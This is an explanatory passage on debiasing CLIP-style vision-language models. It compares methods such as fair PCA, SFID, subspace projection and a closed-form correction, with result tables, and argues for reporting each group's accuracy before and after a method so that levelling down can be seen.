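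Losses are easier to justify when one group's loss makes another's gain possible, as when groups compete for limited places in image search results. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses of this kind, and also losses that remove an entrenched advantage. Their example is college sport, where few colleges could afford to fund every team as generously as the most prestigious men's teams.

They also allow for levelling down as a protest. A county in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. A developer could similarly withhold a model's best performance until the model worked for everyone, but would need a plan for what happens next.

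With harmful labels, a lower rate is an improvement. If a model labels 25% of one group and 5% of another "criminal", cutting both rates to 1% narrows the gap and leaves neither group worse off. Equality also matters here regardless of the number of errors, because an insult that falls mostly on one group conveys something about the whole group. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a related point about law, citing the US Supreme Court's view that segregated schools expressed a message of racial inferiority. A tester therefore has to decide whether a label benefits or harms people before counting a change in its rate as a gain.

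### Removing dimensions and directions

Most methods for CLIP-style models leave the two encoders unchanged and edit the vectors they produce. The simplest, CLIP-clip, measures how much each of a vector's 512 entries reveals about a person's gender and deletes the most revealing ones. In a 2023 comparison, Ali and colleagues found that this narrowed gaps but made the model less accurate. For one version of CLIP, keeping 400 entries lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.2% to 54.4%, and keeping 256 lowered it to 37.1%. Accuracy falls because each entry also holds information about unrelated things such as cars and food, which is lost when the entry is deleted.

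Fair PCA removes a direction instead of whole entries. For two genders, it works like this:

1. Compute the average vector for images of women and for images of men.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which they differ.
3. Remove that component from every image vector and every prompt vector.

The two averages are then identical, so any prompt is, on average, equally similar to images of men and women. The selection rates can still differ if one group's scores are more spread out. Ali and colleagues found that fair PCA reduced the demographic parity gap well for both gender and race. It left ImageNet accuracy at 59.2%.

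A later method called SFID replaces the 100 most revealing entries with neutral values, taken from images whose gender a classifier finds hard to guess. When Zhao and colleagues tested it, a simple classifier could still guess gender from the edited vectors 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. Their own method, subspace projection, removes several directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess the attribute from the vectors.
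2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat.
4. Add back one fixed neutral value along the removed directions. It is the same for every image, so it can't bring back differences between groups.

After the removal of five directions, the guesses about gender were right 67.7% of the time, where 50% is chance.

The effect on the model's decisions was smaller. On the occupations in FACET, subspace projection narrowed the average gender gap from 11.6 to 9.9 points for CLIP ViT-B/32, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. SFID's gap was 10.2 points, but the standard deviations are about 0.8, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The gender skew of search results fell further, from 0.172 to 0.070, and the model found the right picture slightly more often. The comparison gives one accuracy and one gap per method, so it doesn't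 show whether women gained or men lost.

### Learned prompts

Berg and colleagues proposed changing the text instead of the images, by adding a few trainable vectors to queries such as "a photo of a smart person". A second network learns to predict each pictured person's gender from the similarity scores, and training adjusts the added vectors until that network fails. A separate penalty keeps ordinary captions matched to their images.

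This method barely affects general accuracy. Ali and colleagues found that it lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 63.8% to 63.2%, but that it reduced bias less than the other methods. It may work mainly on queries like those used in training. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, and gender MaxSkew fell from 0.219 to 0.119 for queries with adjectives, but only from 0.198 to 0.193 for queries about activities.

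### A closed-form correction

The methods so far need images with group labels. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, use only text, with no training:

1. A language model rewrites a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" for each group, for example as "a photo of a male doctor", with several paraphrases. The method averages the vectors for each group.
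2. It subtracts one group's average from another's. Both contain "doctor", which largely cancels, so what remains is mostly gender.
3. It splits each image or prompt vector into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it.
4. It shrinks the first part and rescales the vector to length 1.

The amount of shrinking follows from a formula, which is why the solution is "closed-form". If loss of meaning is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original, the method chooses the point where

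attribute part kept / original attribute part = loss of meaning / loss of meaning from removing the whole part

Suppose the attribute part has length 0.6 and the rest has length 0.8. Removing the whole attribute part would lower the similarity to the original vector by 0.20, from 1 to 0.80. The formula keeps 40% of the attribute part (0.24 of 0.6) and lowers the similarity only to 0.92, a drop of 0.08, which is 40% of the drop from full removal.

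On FACET, the average gender gap in true positive rate fell from 8.9 to 8.3 points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, stayed almost the same (70.7 against 70.8). SFID widened the gap to 9.3 points in the same test. Lian and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the similarity between vectors, not to accuracy, so it doesn't cover any group's accuracy.

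### Switching off attribute features

An and colleagues try to find the parts of the model that respond to gender, age or race. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each feature tends to represent something a person can recognize.

1. Train the autoencoder on faces or captions, without group labels.
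2. Using labelled examples, find features that are active for at least 90% of one group but don't meet that threshold for any other group, and pick the strongest for each group.
3. Set those features to zero and rebuild the vector.
4. Mix the rebuilt vector with the original, 60% to 40%.

The table shows gender MaxSkew for searches of FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16, depending on which encoder An and colleagues edited.

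| Queries | Original | Text encoder edited | Image encoder edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.219 | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| Occupations | 0.335 | 0.162 | 0.215 |
| Activities | 0.198 | 0.142 | 0.200 |
| Stereotypes | 0.325 | 0.081 | 0.183 |

In the image encoder, switching off the gender features reduced skew from about 0.2 to 0.139, but switching off random features reduced it to 0.141. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from rebuilding the vectors. The age and race features did matter. Switching off the age features, for example, reduced age skew to 0.832, compared with 0.958 for random features.

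A stronger edit makes the model less accurate. On an easy test with ten kinds of object, accuracy was 99.5% with no edit to the image encoder, 97.5% at the 60% mix and 59.1% with rebuilt vectors alone. That last setting also gave the lowest gender skew, 0.106. Ranking pictures at random would give almost no skew, so a better fairness score isn't evidence of a fairer model when accuracy falls this much.

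### Does correcting one attribute help its combinations?

Correcting for gender can balance men and women overall while older women remain worst off. Suppose four equal-sized groups have these average margins between "doctor" and "nurse", in thousandths of cosine similarity, and a correction lowers all men's margins by 2 and raises all women's by 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 3 | 1 |
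| Older men | 1 | −1 |
| Younger women | 1 | 3 |
| Older women | −5 | −3 |

Men averaged 2 and women −2 before, and both average 0 afterwards. But the gap between the highest and lowest combinations of gender and age has only fallen from 8 to 6, and older women are still at the bottom.

Correcting for one attribute can also change others. Zhao and colleagues used subspace projection to remove ten directions for one attribute, then measured how well a simple classifier could guess each attribute. The figures are percentages, and random guessing would give 14.3 for race, 50 for gender and 11.1 for age.

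| Attribute removed | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 94.7 | 60.2 |
| Gender | 71.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Race | 19.1 | 68.3 | 47.5 |
| Age | 30.8 | 55.5 | 29.6 |

Removing age erased more information about gender than removing gender did. That might reduce gender bias, but the removed directions probably also carried information that the model needs for other tasks. In the experiments by An and colleagues, switching off the age features at full strength lowered gender skew from 0.106 to 0.092, compared with random features, but raised race skew from 0.576 to 0.630.

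Lian and colleagues scored several methods directly on combinations of attributes. The first two columns of results are for recognizing blond hair in CelebA, with four groups by gender and age. The gap there is in true positive rate, in percentage points. The last two columns are for image search on COCO, with four groups by gender and skin tone. Recall is the share of searches that return the right picture in the top five.

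| Method | F1 | Gap | Recall | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.0 | 25.1 | 83.8 | 0.134 |
| Closed-form correction | 56.5 | 23.6 | 81.1 | 0.101 |
| SFID | 52.8 | 23.9 | 77.4 | 0.132 |
| Removing directions from prompts only | 49.3 | 26.0 | 74.5 | 0.136 |

Removing directions from only the prompts made every column worse. The same method reduced skew for gender alone from 0.203 to 0.141 on another image set, Flickr30K, so its success on one attribute didn't carry over to this combination. The closed-form correction improved both combined scores and reduced search quality less than the other methods did.

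The CelebA gaps need checking, however, because two of the figures Lian and colleagues report can't both follow the printed formulas. Before the correction, the average gap between pairs of groups was 45.0 points for the worse of the two labels. With four groups, that average can't exceed two-thirds of the largest gap, so the largest gap for that label would be at least 67.5 points. Averaged over both labels, the largest gap would be at least 33.8 points, but the reported figure is 25.1.

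### Fairness without harm

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) makes the absence of levelling down a condition. A method passes only if, for every group a,

average error on group a after the method ≤ average error on group a with ordinary training

The comparison needs a good baseline, since almost any method can beat a badly trained model. For each dataset, the researchers trained many versions in the ordinary way and picked the one whose accuracy on each of two groups came closest to the best any version reached for that group. They then tested 13 methods on seven datasets, six with people and one with birds.

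The table leaves out RandAugment, which distorts the training images at random and was not designed for fairness. It sorts the 83 test results of the other 12 methods. One result is missing because one method couldn't handle one dataset.

| Change from ordinary training | Results |
|---|---|
| Both groups gain | 22 |
| Worse-off group gains, better-off group loses | 9 |
| Both groups lose | 39 |
| Worse-off group loses, better-off group gains | 13 |

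Nearly half of the attempts made the model worse for both groups. Many of the changes are small, and about half of the results fell into a different category on the test data than on the data used to choose a model, so some of the changes are probably noise.

RandAugment passed the condition on all seven datasets, but that doesn't mean the gap between the groups shrank. Calculated from the average results, it widened slightly on five datasets and narrowed on two, as in the last row of the invented table.

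Two methods that penalize differences between groups during training show what a parity score can hide. The task was to recognize wavy hair in CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The parity score is 100 when men and women receive the label at the same rate.

| Training | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy | Gap | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 67.2 |
| GapReg | 83.2 | 89.1 | 5.9 | 75.9 |
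| MCDP | 77.1 | 84.7 | 7.5 | 93.1 |

GapReg narrowed both the demographic parity gap and the accuracy gap by levelling down. MCDP came close to demographic parity, but both groups lost about 6 points of accuracy and the accuracy gap widened. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the groups' base rates differ.

The researchers also tested two debiasing methods for CLIP itself, SFID and FairerCLIP. FairerCLIP reduces the statistical dependence between the vectors and the group. Each pair gives the lower group accuracy first.

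| Task and groups | CLIP | SFID | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, by gender (CelebA) | 67.4, 83.4 | 66.4, 80.1 | 67.3, 82.9 |
| Gender, by race (UTKFace) | 95.9, 97.8 | 96.0, 97.6 | 96.1, 97.8 |
| Race, by gender (FairFace) | 57.2, 57.5 | 51.6, 54.0 | 56.4, 57.3 |

On wavy hair, SFID narrowed the gap from 16.0 to 13.7 points, but both groups lost accuracy. On FairFace, it lowered accuracy for both groups and widened the gap. The only gains for a lower-scoring group were on UTKFace, and they were 0.2 points or less.

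Generative models show the opposite pattern. Averaged over the datasets with accuracy scores, moving from the smallest to the largest LLaVA-1.6 model widened the gap from 3.9 to 7.3 points, but accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 66.1% to 66.9%. A user choosing by the gap alone would pick the smallest model, which is less accurate for both groups.

### Report every group, before and after

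Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that fairness reports usually reduce the results for two or more groups to one difference, which hides who gained and who lost. Publishing each group's size and its scores before and after the method, on the same images, would fix this. For SFID on wavy hair, the report would give "67.4 to 66.4 and 83.4 to 80.1" instead of "a gap of 16.0, now 13.7".

Besides the details that any fairness figure needs, the same table should include:

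- combinations of attributes, even if the method corrects only one of them;

- accuracy on ordinary tasks, such as recognizing objects;
- a baseline that the developer tuned as carefully as the new method;
- the variation between training runs, if the method involves training.
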